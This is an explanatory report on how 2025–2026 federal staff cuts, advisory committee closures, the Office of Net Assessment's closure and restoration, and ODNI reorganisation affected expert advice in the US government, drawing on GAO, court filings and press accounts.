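Headcount is the easiest measure to obtain, but it counts a new assistant the same as an economist with 30 years of experience. By January 2026 the National Science Foundation had lost 32 percent of its staff, the EPA 24 percent and HHS 20 percent, according to GAO. Some small analytic offices lost more. The Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which studies risks to the financial system, had already lost half its workforce when it planned another round of resignation offers for May 2026, according to Public Citizen's *$11 Billion Resignation Program*.

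Counting lost years of service can give a very different result from counting lost staff. Suppose an office has 100 people who average 15 years' service, or 1,500 years in total. If 20 people who average 25 years take a resignation offer, headcount falls by 20 percent, but the office loses 500 years, or 33 percent of its accumulated experience. If the office instead dismisses 20 probationers who average one year, it loses only 20 years, or about 1 percent. Average service among the remaining 80 then rises from 15 years to 18.5, even though the office has lost the people who would have replaced its veterans.

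The government lost large numbers of both new and experienced employees in 2025. The number with less than two years' experience fell by about 161,000, from 16.2 to 10.3 percent of the workforce, according to DeSilver. That drop equals about two-thirds of the net fall in the workforce, but the hiring freeze explains much of it, so it doesn't rule out that the cuts mainly removed experienced staff. Agencies hired about 147,000 fewer people in 2025 than in 2024, while many earlier recruits passed the two-year mark, so the number of newcomers would have dropped sharply even if none of them had been fired.

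Departure rates are a better guide to who left. Across 11 agencies with health or safety missions, 19 percent of probationers left in 2025, compared with 15 percent of all employees, according to GAO. Most of the probationers resigned or retired. The gap was wider at several science agencies:

| Agency | All employees who left | Probationers who left |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 22.5% | 38.3% |
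| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 27.2% | 35.9% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 24.2% | 28.8% |

Many long-serving staff also appear to have left. Retirements in 2026 were slightly below normal, which Haddad attributes partly to the many people eligible to retire who had already left in 2025. Years of service are an imperfect measure of expertise, because someone can spend 20 years in routine work and a new recruit may bring 20 years of relevant experience from a university.

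The best-known estimate of lost scientific expertise comes from *Science* magazine, which used OPM's employment data in January 2026 to count departures among federal employees with PhDs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) or health fields. It found that 10,109 had left in 2025, or 14 percent of those employed at the end of 2024. They made up only 3 percent of all federal departures, according to The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. Most had quit or retired. The figure of 10,109 does not subtract new hires, although FlowingData's *10k fewer STEM PhDs employed by the federal government* (2026) describes it as the amount by which the group shrank.

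*Science* also compared departures with hires at 14 research agencies. The agencies lost 11 STEM PhDs for each one they hired, a net loss of 4,224. More than 1,100 of the departures were at NIH. The Wildlife Society's *Discovering the impacts of brain drain and disinvestment* reports that the Forest Service, the EPA and NOAA lost the highest shares of their PhDs, and that on average the agencies lost three times as many as in 2024. It attributes the same figures to the journal *Nature*.

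Stand Up For Science (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, says the 14 agencies lost 106,636 years of experience. The ratio of departures to hires implies that about 4,600 PhDs left those agencies. If the total covers only them, the average is about 23 years each, which would suggest that the agencies lost mainly people near the end of their careers. If it covers all 10,109 departures, the average is less than 11 years, which would suggest a more even mixture.

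The *Science* count probably understates the loss, because the data OPM had published by then ended in November, before most of NASA's departures. The count also leaves out experts without a STEM or health doctorate, such as an experienced forecaster with a master's degree or a historian of Russia.

Occupation codes let researchers track kinds of work across the government. DeSilver found that the number of information technology managers fell by 13,986 in 2025, while agencies were also buying AI tools. But the codes are broad. Two economists may share a code even if one studies consumer prices and the other studies bank failures, and neither could quickly take over the other's job.

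In August 2026 the Partnership for Public Service matched 20,557 people who had taken deferred resignation with new hires in the same occupation and part of an agency, often at more junior levels, according to MeriTalk. OPM objected that one occupation code can cover hundreds of different jobs, which means many of these hires were probably not true replacements. It also said that more than 85 percent of those who resigned under the program had no match. OPM presented this as proof that the reductions were real, but if OPM is right, agencies have replaced even less of the lost expertise than the Partnership's figures suggest.

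## Expert panels and advisory committees ended in 2025

The government closed about 160 advisory committees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, roughly four times the usual number, and replaced the members of several others. Most committee members have jobs outside government, so counts of departing federal employees largely exclude the expertise lost when a committee closes.

### How an advisory committee works

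Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because of a perception that some committees duplicated others' work, were inefficient and lacked adequate oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. Under the act, a committee can't meet until it has a charter that describes its duties, its expected cost and the expertise its members need. The membership must be fairly balanced in points of view and in the skills the work requires.

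The detailed rules are in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), part of the online edition of federal regulations. An agency must normally announce each meeting at least seven days ahead. The public can attend unless the agency gives a written legal reason for closing it, and anyone can submit a written statement. The chair must certify detailed minutes within 90 days, and the committee's reports go to the Library of Congress, where the public can read them.

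The agency keeps a good deal of control over a committee. A federal employee calls the meetings, usually approves the agenda and can adjourn them. Whoever appointed the members can generally remove them at any time, and officials can reject their advice. Most committees expire after two years unless the agency or the president renews them. An agency head can close a committee that the agency created, but not one that Congress required.

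Outside advisers can have practical experience that agency staff lack. Hilary Babcock, an infectious disease researcher, served on a committee that advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on hospital infections. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), she says that CDC officials know the literature but don't work in hospitals, so they may not see what it takes to put a finding into practice. Outsiders can also contradict an agency's leaders without risking their careers. Juan Meza, a mathematician, recalls that a committee advised the Department of Energy against an investment in supercomputers, and the department's leaders reluctantly agreed.

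A generative AI tool can summarize the literature and list objections to a draft in minutes, and it may find objections that a committee would miss. But the official who asked for the critique can keep it private or ask again until the answer is milder. Committee members object under their own names in meetings that reporters and other experts can attend, and they can keep raising their objections afterward.

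### The closures and dismissals

On Inauguration Day in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of many of its expert boards. By the fall it had formally closed three and left about a dozen others empty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. But the department refilled its Homeland Security Advisory Council. The new members included the former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, the radio host Mark Levin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom it had just removed from the council.

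On January 28 the EPA emailed the members of its Science Advisory Board and its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee that it was "resetting" both panels, Michigan Public reported. The board advises on the science behind the agency's rules, and the committee helps the agency set air quality standards. The EPA said it wanted to reverse the panels' politicization under President Biden.

The clean air seats stayed empty for more than a year. In March 2026 EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin filled them without choosing any academic researchers, who usually make up most of the committee, according to *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026). His choices included industry representatives and two members from state air pollution agencies. The new Science Advisory Board, announced in April, is more academic, with 21 of its 37 members from universities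 and five from industry, including two from the chemical company Chemours. Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) describes a continuing fight in which each administration purges its predecessor's boards. The clean air committee's membership matters because courts give its advice heavy weight when they review EPA rules, according to an environmental lawyer in Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*.

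President Trump ended several committees by name in an executive order of February 19, 2025, "Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy." One was a panel on long COVID that had not yet met. He also told his aides to identify other committees that were unnecessary, and closures across the government followed.

Several committees on official statistics closed soon afterward. The Department of Commerce ended 14 committees on February 28, saying that they had fulfilled their purposes, according to its *Federal Advisory Committees*. The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* (2025) reported that the department published a formal notice in June covering three committees that advised the Census Bureau. The Department of Labor closed the technical committee that advised the Bureau of Labor Statistics, also saying that its mission was complete.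 Susan Houseman, the economist who chaired it, said the committee had still been helping the bureau modernize its surveys.

Members of the Census Bureau's scientific committee have since formed an independent committee and published recommendations. They can still criticize the bureau in public, but they have lost the staff support and access to officials that federal rules require agencies to provide.

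The CDC's hospital infection committee closed on March 31. It had been working on *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that spreads in hospitals. In August 2026 Babcock said the CDC still had only interim guidance on it. In April 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. closed the committee that recommended which genetic diseases states should screen newborns for.

In August the Department of Energy merged the work of six specialist committees into one, which first met in March 2026. NASA closed five science committees the same month. According to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, Nicola Fox, NASA's science chief, says the agency still gets advice in other ways, including through the National Academies. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, citing constitutional questions about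 members whom the Senate had not confirmed.

Officials still sought outside advice, sometimes without following the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In April 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five researchers who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change. The department did not announce the group, which met in private. Its report disputed the finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health. Emails released in a lawsuit showed that the department's own reviewers had called parts of the report "misleading" and "factually incorrect" before publication. In January 2026 a court ruled for the two advocacy groups that had sued over the secrecy.

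### The number of committees closed

Bloomberg Law took its count of about 160 closures from a database kept by the General Services Administration, which oversees the committees. Six of the closures came before Trump took office. Since 1997 the government had closed an average of 39 committees a year and created 47, so the total usually grew slightly. The Trump administration had created six committees by late October 2025.

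| Body | Committees closed in 2025 | Share of its committees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government (fiscal year) | About 160 | 15% |
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | 75 of 273 | 27% |
| National Science Foundation | 14 of 52 | 27% |
| NASA | 6 of 11 | 55% |

The HHS figures come from *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. A separate analysis by *Nature*, republished in *Scientific American*, counted 77 committee closures at HHS and found that the department had closed more than ten in only one earlier year since 1997.

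Trump had also tried to cut committees in his first term, ordering agencies in 2019 to end about a third of those not required by law. Congress had created more than 580 of the roughly 1,000 committees that existed in 2025, so a third of the rest would be about 140. The 2025 closures somewhat exceeded that number, although Congress may have created some of the closed committees.

Large cuts also have an older precedent, which is missing from the database because its records start in 1997. An executive order called for terminating committees in 1993, and the number of committees not required by statute fell by 41 percent between then and 2011, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure.

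The total for 2025 overstates the loss of policy advice in one respect. Of the 75 committees that HHS closed, 49 were at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and most of those reviewed grant applications. NIH moved much of that work to temporary panels, which are not subject to the act's rules on balanced membership. Christoph Buettner, who chaired one of the old committees and now leads a new panel, said that the quality of review had suffered.

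In other ways the total understates the change, because many surviving committees seldom met. HHS held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years. Committees at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met on 15 days, down from 41 in 2024. But the FDA's use of outside advice had been declining for much longer. Abrams cites a study that found the agency consulted committees on 55 percent of new drug approvals in 2010 and 6 percent in 2021.

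### Cost, redundancy and conflicts of interest

The White House told Michigan Public that the closed committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective," but did not explain why it had closed particular ones. The Department of Agriculture gave financial constraints as its final reason for closing a committee on the fruit and vegetable industry. That committee had spent $81,000 in its last fiscal year, mostly on flying members to Washington, and James Benson, a member, said it was willing to meet online. If all 160 committees cost about that much, closing them would save $13 million a year. Even if they cost ten times as much, the savings would be about 0.3 percent of the $41 billion a year that Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute estimated in savings from the workforce cuts.

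The claim that the committees were redundant is harder to assess. Agencies had recommended keeping almost a third of the committees that the administration closed. The State Department wrote that a council on American schools overseas gave it insights it could not get elsewhere. Agencies may be too attached to their own committees, but they are well placed to know whether they use the advice. Some closures were easier to justify. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official who opposes the scale of the cuts, accepts that some panels outlive their purpose. The Department of Energy's merger may have reduced overlap, though Meza doubts that one committee can advise well on so many fields.

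Kennedy gave conflicts of interest as a reason for dismissing the CDC's vaccine advisers, and accused them of acting as a "rubber stamp" for drug companies. Such conflicts are a risk because vaccine researchers often work with manufacturers. But agencies already had to check members' financial interests, and applicants to the vaccine committee had to submit conflict-of-interest forms. A secretary who found a serious conflict could have removed only that member.

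### The vaccine committee and the childhood schedule

On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, and two days later he announced the first replacements. Federal judge Brian Murphy wrote in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that choosing members had historically taken about two years. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued over Kennedy's vaccine policies and later added the committee's replacement to their case.

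The new committee voted to weaken several recommendations, including the one for hepatitis B vaccination at birth, where the vote was 8 to 3. Jim O'Neill, then leading the CDC, made the largest change to the childhood schedule without the committee. On January 5, 2026, he cut the number of vaccinations recommended as routine for children from 17 to 11.

The schedule has legal force in several programs. For example, insurers must cover recommended vaccines at no cost to the patient, and Medicaid benefits depend partly on the schedule. Usually, a working group of the committee studies the research and drafts a recommendation. The full committee then considers how common and serious the disease is, the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, the quality of the evidence and the cost of vaccination. It votes in public, and the CDC director adopts or rejects the recommendation in writing.

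When the committee considered HPV vaccination for adults aged 27 to 45, it found that the benefits varied between individuals and that a routine recommendation would be expensive. It therefore left the choice to patients and their doctors.

In January 2026 O'Neill changed the vaccine schedule on the recommendation of the heads of NIH, the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, none of whom belonged to the CDC or the committee. President Trump had asked for a comparison with other countries a month earlier, and O'Neill cited a written review of their practices and talks with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. He also said he had consulted CDC and FDA officials responsible for vaccine safety. Experts therefore had some input, but no independent panel questioned the evidence in public before the change took effect. Government lawyers argued that the CDC could change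 the schedule without consulting the committee.

Murphy rejected that argument on March 16, 2026, and blocked the new schedule. He reasoned that the CDC had to consider the committee's advice because Congress had tied insurance coverage and other benefits to the committee's recommendations. He did not decide how many vaccines children should get. He also suspended the new committee's votes and 13 of its 15 members, after finding that at most six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. The ruling is preliminary. Murphy found that the medical groups were likely to win but has not reached a final judgment.

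The administration appealed only the suspension of the members. In its *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), it objected that Murphy had suspended almost all of them because he considered the whole appointment process tainted, which left too few to hold a vote. It had argued that he should suspend only enough members to correct an imbalance. At a hearing on October 6, 2026, Chief Judge David Barron of the appeals court also questioned the suspension order, saying it was hard to know what harm the order was meant to address.

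By then the committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and had canceled two meetings, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). The administration said it could not issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines without enough members, and was reluctant to appoint more in case the court blocked them too.

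## The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, closed and reopened

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth disbanded the Office of Net Assessment, a team of the Pentagon's own analysts with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year. By October he had restored the office, but at a lower rank within the Pentagon.

### How a net assessment works

In 1973, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger agreed to create the office to give the secretary of defense independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall, the founding director, developed its method and stayed until 2015. This history comes from *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an essay by former staff member Andrew Krepinevich on the website of the think tank CNAS.

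Intelligence agencies mostly study foreign countries, while a net assessment starts by comparing a rival with the United States. Analysts count ships, aircraft and troops, and also compare how each side's officers plan to fight, how much military spending each economy can bear, and how each government tends to behave. Marshall drew on history, economics and cultural studies as well as military data, according to *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (Yang, 2025).

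The analysts then follow the differences over decades. Yang says the office looked 10 to 50 years ahead, while most of the Pentagon dealt with the present. The analysts look mainly for asymmetries, which are differences between the two sides that are likely to last and one side can exploit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's missile costs $2 million and the defending navy fires two $4 million interceptors at each one. The defender then spends four times as much as the attacker. A count of today's ships and missiles might show the defender ahead, but the cost difference would help the attacker for as long as it lasted. The analysts would therefore ask why it lasts. Perhaps nobody can build a cheaper interceptor, or perhaps the defender's admirals have always preferred expensive ones. The analysts would also look for anything that could end it, such as a new weapon or a change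 in the attacker's strategy.

Finally, the analysts tell the secretary what they think the problem is. Yang calls the method diagnostic. In the missile example, the analysts might end by asking whether large ships can still operate near the rival's coast, and let others decide which ships to build. The office sometimes went beyond diagnosis. Yang credits it with advocating Air-Sea Battle, a concept for how the Air Force and Navy should fight together.

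Defenders of the office most readily cite its work on China. In the 1990s most of Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international community as it became more integrated. The office's analysts studied the Chinese leadership and concluded that China intended to build the capabilities needed to overturn the American-led order. Krepinevich calls their findings prescient, and China's military growth since then supports the general direction of the forecast. But the office's specific projects remain classified, so outsiders can't see how confident the analysts were, what timetable they expected, or how many of their other warnings proved wrong.

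### The closure and the restoration

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, urged Hegseth in January 2025 to close the office, according to The Independent. On February 7 Grassley wrote to Hegseth questioning whether the office was still necessary. He asked for information about the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and its contracts over the previous decade.

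In a March 13 memo described in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, Hegseth ordered managers to move the office's civilian employees to other "mission critical positions" in the department and return its military officers to their services. He told the Pentagon's acquisition chief to have contracting officials end all of the office's contracts. He gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities.

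The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" and that the department was still committed to forward-looking strategic assessments. The next day a Pentagon account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax," President Trump's term for the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. Yang concludes that the closure was at least partly political. The post shows that some of the Pentagon's own publicity staff were hostile to the office. It is weaker evidence of Hegseth's motives, since he had also ordered a plan to rebuild the office.

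That plan was due in mid-April. On October 24, more than seven months after the memo, *The Washington Post* reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. Its budget was also smaller.

The office's current status is harder to establish. The July 2026 edition of *Department of Defense Key Officials*, a directory of senior posts published by the Pentagon's historians, lists the director of net assessment among "former and disestablished positions" (Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, 2026). (An executive order of September 2025 allows the department to call itself the Department of War.) According to the entry, Hegseth abolished both the office and the director's post on March 13, 2025, the same day the term of the last director listed, James Baker, ended. The entry does not mention the office's restoration, and the directory still listed the post in the same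 section in August (Department of Defense, 2026).

This does not necessarily mean that the office closed a second time. The entry mainly concerns the director's post. The director was a principal staff assistant, an official who advises the secretary and deputy secretary directly, and restoring the office at a lower rank would not bring back that post. The same part of the directory includes a privacy and civil liberties post that Hegseth demoted in October 2025.

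The historians do record some revivals. In 2001, for example, a deputy secretary of defense brought back the post of assistant secretary for international security policy, three years after it was abolished. The most likely explanation is therefore that the office exists but the old directorship does not. The historians may also not have updated the directory yet, since they call it incomplete and ask readers to report errors.

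The directory's list of current officials, updated on July 27, 2026, includes nobody responsible for net assessment, though the office's head may be too junior to be listed. The list does not show who runs the restored office, whom that person reports to or what the staff have produced. The staff may be producing assessments even if none are published, because their predecessors' assessments were classified too.

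### The dispute over the office's value

Grassley had targeted the office for years. In 2020 he proposed an amendment to cut its budget to $10 million a year. *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts To Famed Russia Collusion* (2025), an article in the conservative outlet The Federalist, reports that he also wrote to the office's director that year. The article focuses on the office's contracts with Stefan Halper, an academic who had been an FBI informant in the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign.

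Halper's work for the FBI explains much of the political anger about these contracts. Whether the Pentagon got useful research for its money is a separate question, and a fair one because the office depended on outside researchers. If it spent the whole $20 million on their work, each of its dozen employees was responsible for about $1.7 million of research a year. The staff would then have used their own judgment largely to choose researchers and tell good studies from bad ones, so poor supervision of contracts would have been a failure in a central part of their job.

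Grassley also doubted that the office was still doing its main job, so he asked about its recent net assessments. In a letter to the department, he cited some of its stranger projects, including a workshop report called *On the Nature of Americans as a Warlike People*. He also cited a *Politico* article about a Pentagon study that suggested Russian President Vladimir Putin had a form of autism.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) reports that the office knowingly funded high-risk research that sometimes produced no tangible results. An office that looks for surprises decades ahead has to fund some ideas that fail, so a few odd studies are weak evidence against it. But this defense works only if the successes are valuable enough to justify the money spent on the failures. Grassley's request for information about the assessments was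 a reasonable way to find out whether they were.

The financial case for closure is weak. Grassley claimed closing the office would save more than $20 million a year. The office cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to a *New York Times* story quoted in Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*. The department planned to keep paying the staff in other jobs, so the saving was probably smaller than the office's budget. Even $20 million is about 0.002 percent of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget.

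Defenders of the office argue that its independence made it valuable. Marshall told his staff, "We're here to inform, not to please." The office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that other officials could not block or soften them. This is the defenders' strongest argument, because an official whose favorite program looks weak in an assessment has an obvious reason to change the wording.

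Thomas Mahnken, a former top Pentagon strategist, questioned the decision to dismantle an office that prepared for long-term competition with major powers. A commentary in 19FortyFive called the closure a "tremendous loss for the national security community." The office had also attracted support from both parties. In 2013, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel considered closing it but kept it open. Two Republican and two Democratic House members had written to Hagel that closing it would be "a serious error," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Keep Net Assessment Office Open*.

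Some of the office's defenders had a stake in the outcome. Krepinevich had worked there, and Breaking Defense expected the canceled contracts to affect several Washington think tanks. These ties are a reason to be cautious about their praise, but people who knew the classified work were also best placed to judge it.

The broadest claim comes from Yang, a China specialist at a university in Singapore, who argues that the United States will understand Chinese strategy less well and be more likely to misjudge China's intentions, while China keeps funding its own long-range assessments. The risk is plausible, but calling the closure "a major win for China" overstates it. Intelligence agencies and other Pentagon offices also study China, and Yang wrote less than three weeks after the closure, long before Hegseth restored the office.

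### What reopening restores

Reassigning the staff did less lasting damage than firing them would have. Employees who stayed at the Pentagon can return, and a new team can read the old assessments if the department kept the files. If most of the former staff do not return, their successors will lack their unwritten knowledge and will need time to learn which outside researchers to trust.

Canceled contracts may be harder to replace. Researchers who lose their funding find other clients, and some may not want to depend on the office again. A gap of several months matters little to a study of the next 30 years if the same people resume it. But a smaller budget would force the new staff to choose which studies to revive, and they may choose badly if they have less experience.

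The change in rank may matter most. Before March 2025 the director advised the secretary and deputy secretary directly. If the new head reports to an under secretary instead, that official could delay an assessment or ask for changes before the secretary sees it. The under secretary for policy, for example, helps write the defense strategy that a net assessment might call into question. A lower rank would make access to the secretary depend more on personal relationships, though an analyst the secretary trusted could still be heard.

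Hegseth's instruction to rebuild the office around his priorities raises a similar problem, because analysts who start from the secretary's priorities are less likely to tell him he has chosen the wrong ones. There is still a good argument for making the work more relevant, since a secretary may ignore papers that seem unrelated to current decisions. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter appointed Baker partly because he wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as long-term studies. But much of the Pentagon already works on near-term threats.

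Parnell's statement and Breaking Defense's account of the memo don't mention replacing the office with AI, and neither does Yang. AI could still help a small team, because a language model can read far more Chinese military writing than a dozen people can. Analysts could also use one to update their comparisons between major assessments.

It is harder to test whether a model can pick out the asymmetry that will matter most in 2045. If the Pentagon gave a current model only the documents that analysts had in 1995 and asked it to forecast China's military growth, a correct answer would prove little, because the model has already learned from its training data how China's military grew. A fair test would need a model trained only on text written before 1995.

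## The National Intelligence Council and its parent office

Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council in May 2025, two months after Hegseth disbanded the Pentagon's strategy office. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies. By July 2026, ODNI had little more than half the staff it had when President Trump returned to office.

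### How the agencies write a joint estimate

The council consists of senior intelligence analysts and experts from inside and outside government. Its National Intelligence Estimates focus on foreign developments and, unlike net assessments, do not directly compare American and foreign forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*.

Senior officials or congressional leaders usually request an estimate, though the council can also start one itself. The director of national intelligence authorizes each estimate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The national intelligence officer responsible for the region or subject then writes the terms of reference, a paper that sets out the main questions, the drafters and the schedule. After the agencies comment on this paper, one or more analysts write a draft, which the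 council critiques before sending it to the agencies. Agency representatives then go through it line by line, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*.

An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the text, as the State Department's intelligence bureau did on Iraq in 2002. Dissents are fairly common, partly because agencies tend to overvalue the intelligence they collect themselves, according to *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

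The intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war led Congress to create ODNI in 2004 and to require standards for analysis. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) says that analysis must be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Analysts must also follow nine rules of tradecraft, which include describing the quality of their sources, separating evidence from assumptions, considering other explanations and explaining any change from earlier judgments.

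The directive also assigns a range of probabilities to the words analysts use:

| Either of these terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

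Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are, not how likely the event is. An analyst could call a coup unlikely based on one source who left the country years ago, or based on reports from a dozen well-placed sources. The probability might be the same, but the analyst should have much less confidence in the first judgment. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

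### The dispute over Tren de Aragua

In late January 2025 Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked for an assessment of Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. The council delivered it in late February as a Sense of the Community memorandum, which is shorter than a full estimate. The council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang.

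On March 15 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport people accused of belonging to the gang. The act applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so the legal case was much stronger if the Venezuelan government controlled the gang. *The New York Times* reported the council's conclusion five days later, and the Justice Department opened a leak investigation.

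CSIS bases its account of what followed on press reports of leaked emails. On March 24 Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, told the council's chair to "rethink" the assessment and produce a new one that reflected "basic common sense." Kent argued that flooding the United States with migrants was a hostile act even if Venezuela's government was not directing the gang. On April 3 he wrote that the document needed some rewriting so that it would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or the president).

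The council finished a second memo on April 7 and kept its main judgment. The memo said that the government of Nicolás Maduro "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. On the directive's scale, "probably" means 55 to 80 percent, so the analysts allowed at least a one-in-five chance that such a policy existed. It is unclear from the wording whether "probably" also applies to the claim about directing operations.

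FBI analysts agreed with much of this but dissented in part. They thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies there and in four South American countries. Their evidence included interviews with detained migrants. Most other agencies did not find the evidence credible, since detainees had reasons to tell questioners what they wanted to hear. The memo explained in half a page how analysts had evaluated the law enforcement sources, and listed developments that could change their minds.

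ODNI released a redacted version of the memo on May 5 under the Freedom of Information Act. In June the American Civil Liberties Union, which was challenging the deportations, asked an appeals court to consider the memo (*Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record*, 2025). The government had relied on an FBI assessment in the same case. Kent was therefore right that opponents would use the memo against the president, but under Directive 203 that is no reason to change a judgment.

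Later in May, Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) write that Collins had refused Kent's request. The council did write the new memo Kent asked for, but it did not reverse its conclusion.

CSIS also gives an innocent explanation for Kent's request. More than a month had passed since the first assessment, and he may have wanted the analysts to consider new interviews with migrants. Policymakers often ask for such updates. But the reported email of April 3 gives a political reason for the request. If the email is genuine, the innocent explanation is hard to accept. An ODNI spokesperson called the newspaper's story about the emails "false and fabricated."

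ODNI accused Collins and Langan-Riekhof of politicizing intelligence. A document it published in August said, without giving evidence, that Gabbard had removed the council's former leaders for leaking classified information to reporters. Either offense would be a good reason to dismiss them. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence for the dismissals, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on supporting the president's agenda, according to PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*.

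### The ODNI 2.0 plan

On August 20, 2025, Gabbard announced a reorganization called ODNI 2.0. ODNI (2025) said the reorganization would cut the office by over 40 percent by the end of September and save more than $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* put the cut at nearly 50 percent and said more than 500 staff had already gone.

The actual cut appears to have been smaller. ODNI's staff fell 35 percent, from about 2,000 in January 2025 to about 1,300 when Gabbard left in June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, though the exact numbers are classified. The savings are also hard to check. The fact sheet gives separate figures for changes to three centers and a university, which total $86 million a year. That leaves at least $614 million, presumably from salaries, contracts and other programs. An ODNI spokeswoman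 later put the savings from Gabbard's cuts at "nearly $1 billion," the Miami Herald reported.

The three centers dealt with foreign influence campaigns, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity. ODNI called them redundant, largely because the council already monitored the same subjects, and moved some of their work and experts to the council and another part of ODNI. This was a reasonable way to remove overlap, but it made the government more dependent on the council.

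Gabbard also closed the Strategic Futures Group, the council's long-range forecasting arm, which mainly published a report on global trends every four years. The fact sheet says that a draft of the 2025 edition violated professional standards to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities, but gives no examples of the violations. A forecast can contradict a president's priorities without breaking Directive 203, which forbids analysts from shaping their judgments to suit a policy.

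ODNI justified the cuts by calling the jobs redundant. Its announcement and fact sheet do not mention AI or claim that software could do the analysts' work. On technology, the fact sheet says only that Gabbard was "leveraging cutting edge technological tools" and would make it easier to sign contracts with companies working on emerging technologies.

### The cuts of 2026 and Clayton's attempt to reverse them

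After Gabbard announced her resignation, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no national security experience, as acting director and told him to shrink the office further. Pulte took over on June 19, 2026. Within days he fired six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. One of its sources called these cuts thoughtful and methodical.

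More rounds of cuts followed, and in July the administration told Congress that about 200 people had left since June 1 through firings and reassignments. That total includes some who left under Gabbard, so it is unclear how many left under Pulte. Most of the 200 were detailees whom ODNI had sent back to their own agencies.

On July 28 Pulte announced a fifth round and a 30 percent reduction in staff but did not say how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). If he was counting from 1,300, 30 percent would be about 390 people, nearly twice the number the administration had just given Congress. The fifth round may explain some of the difference, or Pulte may have started from a different total.

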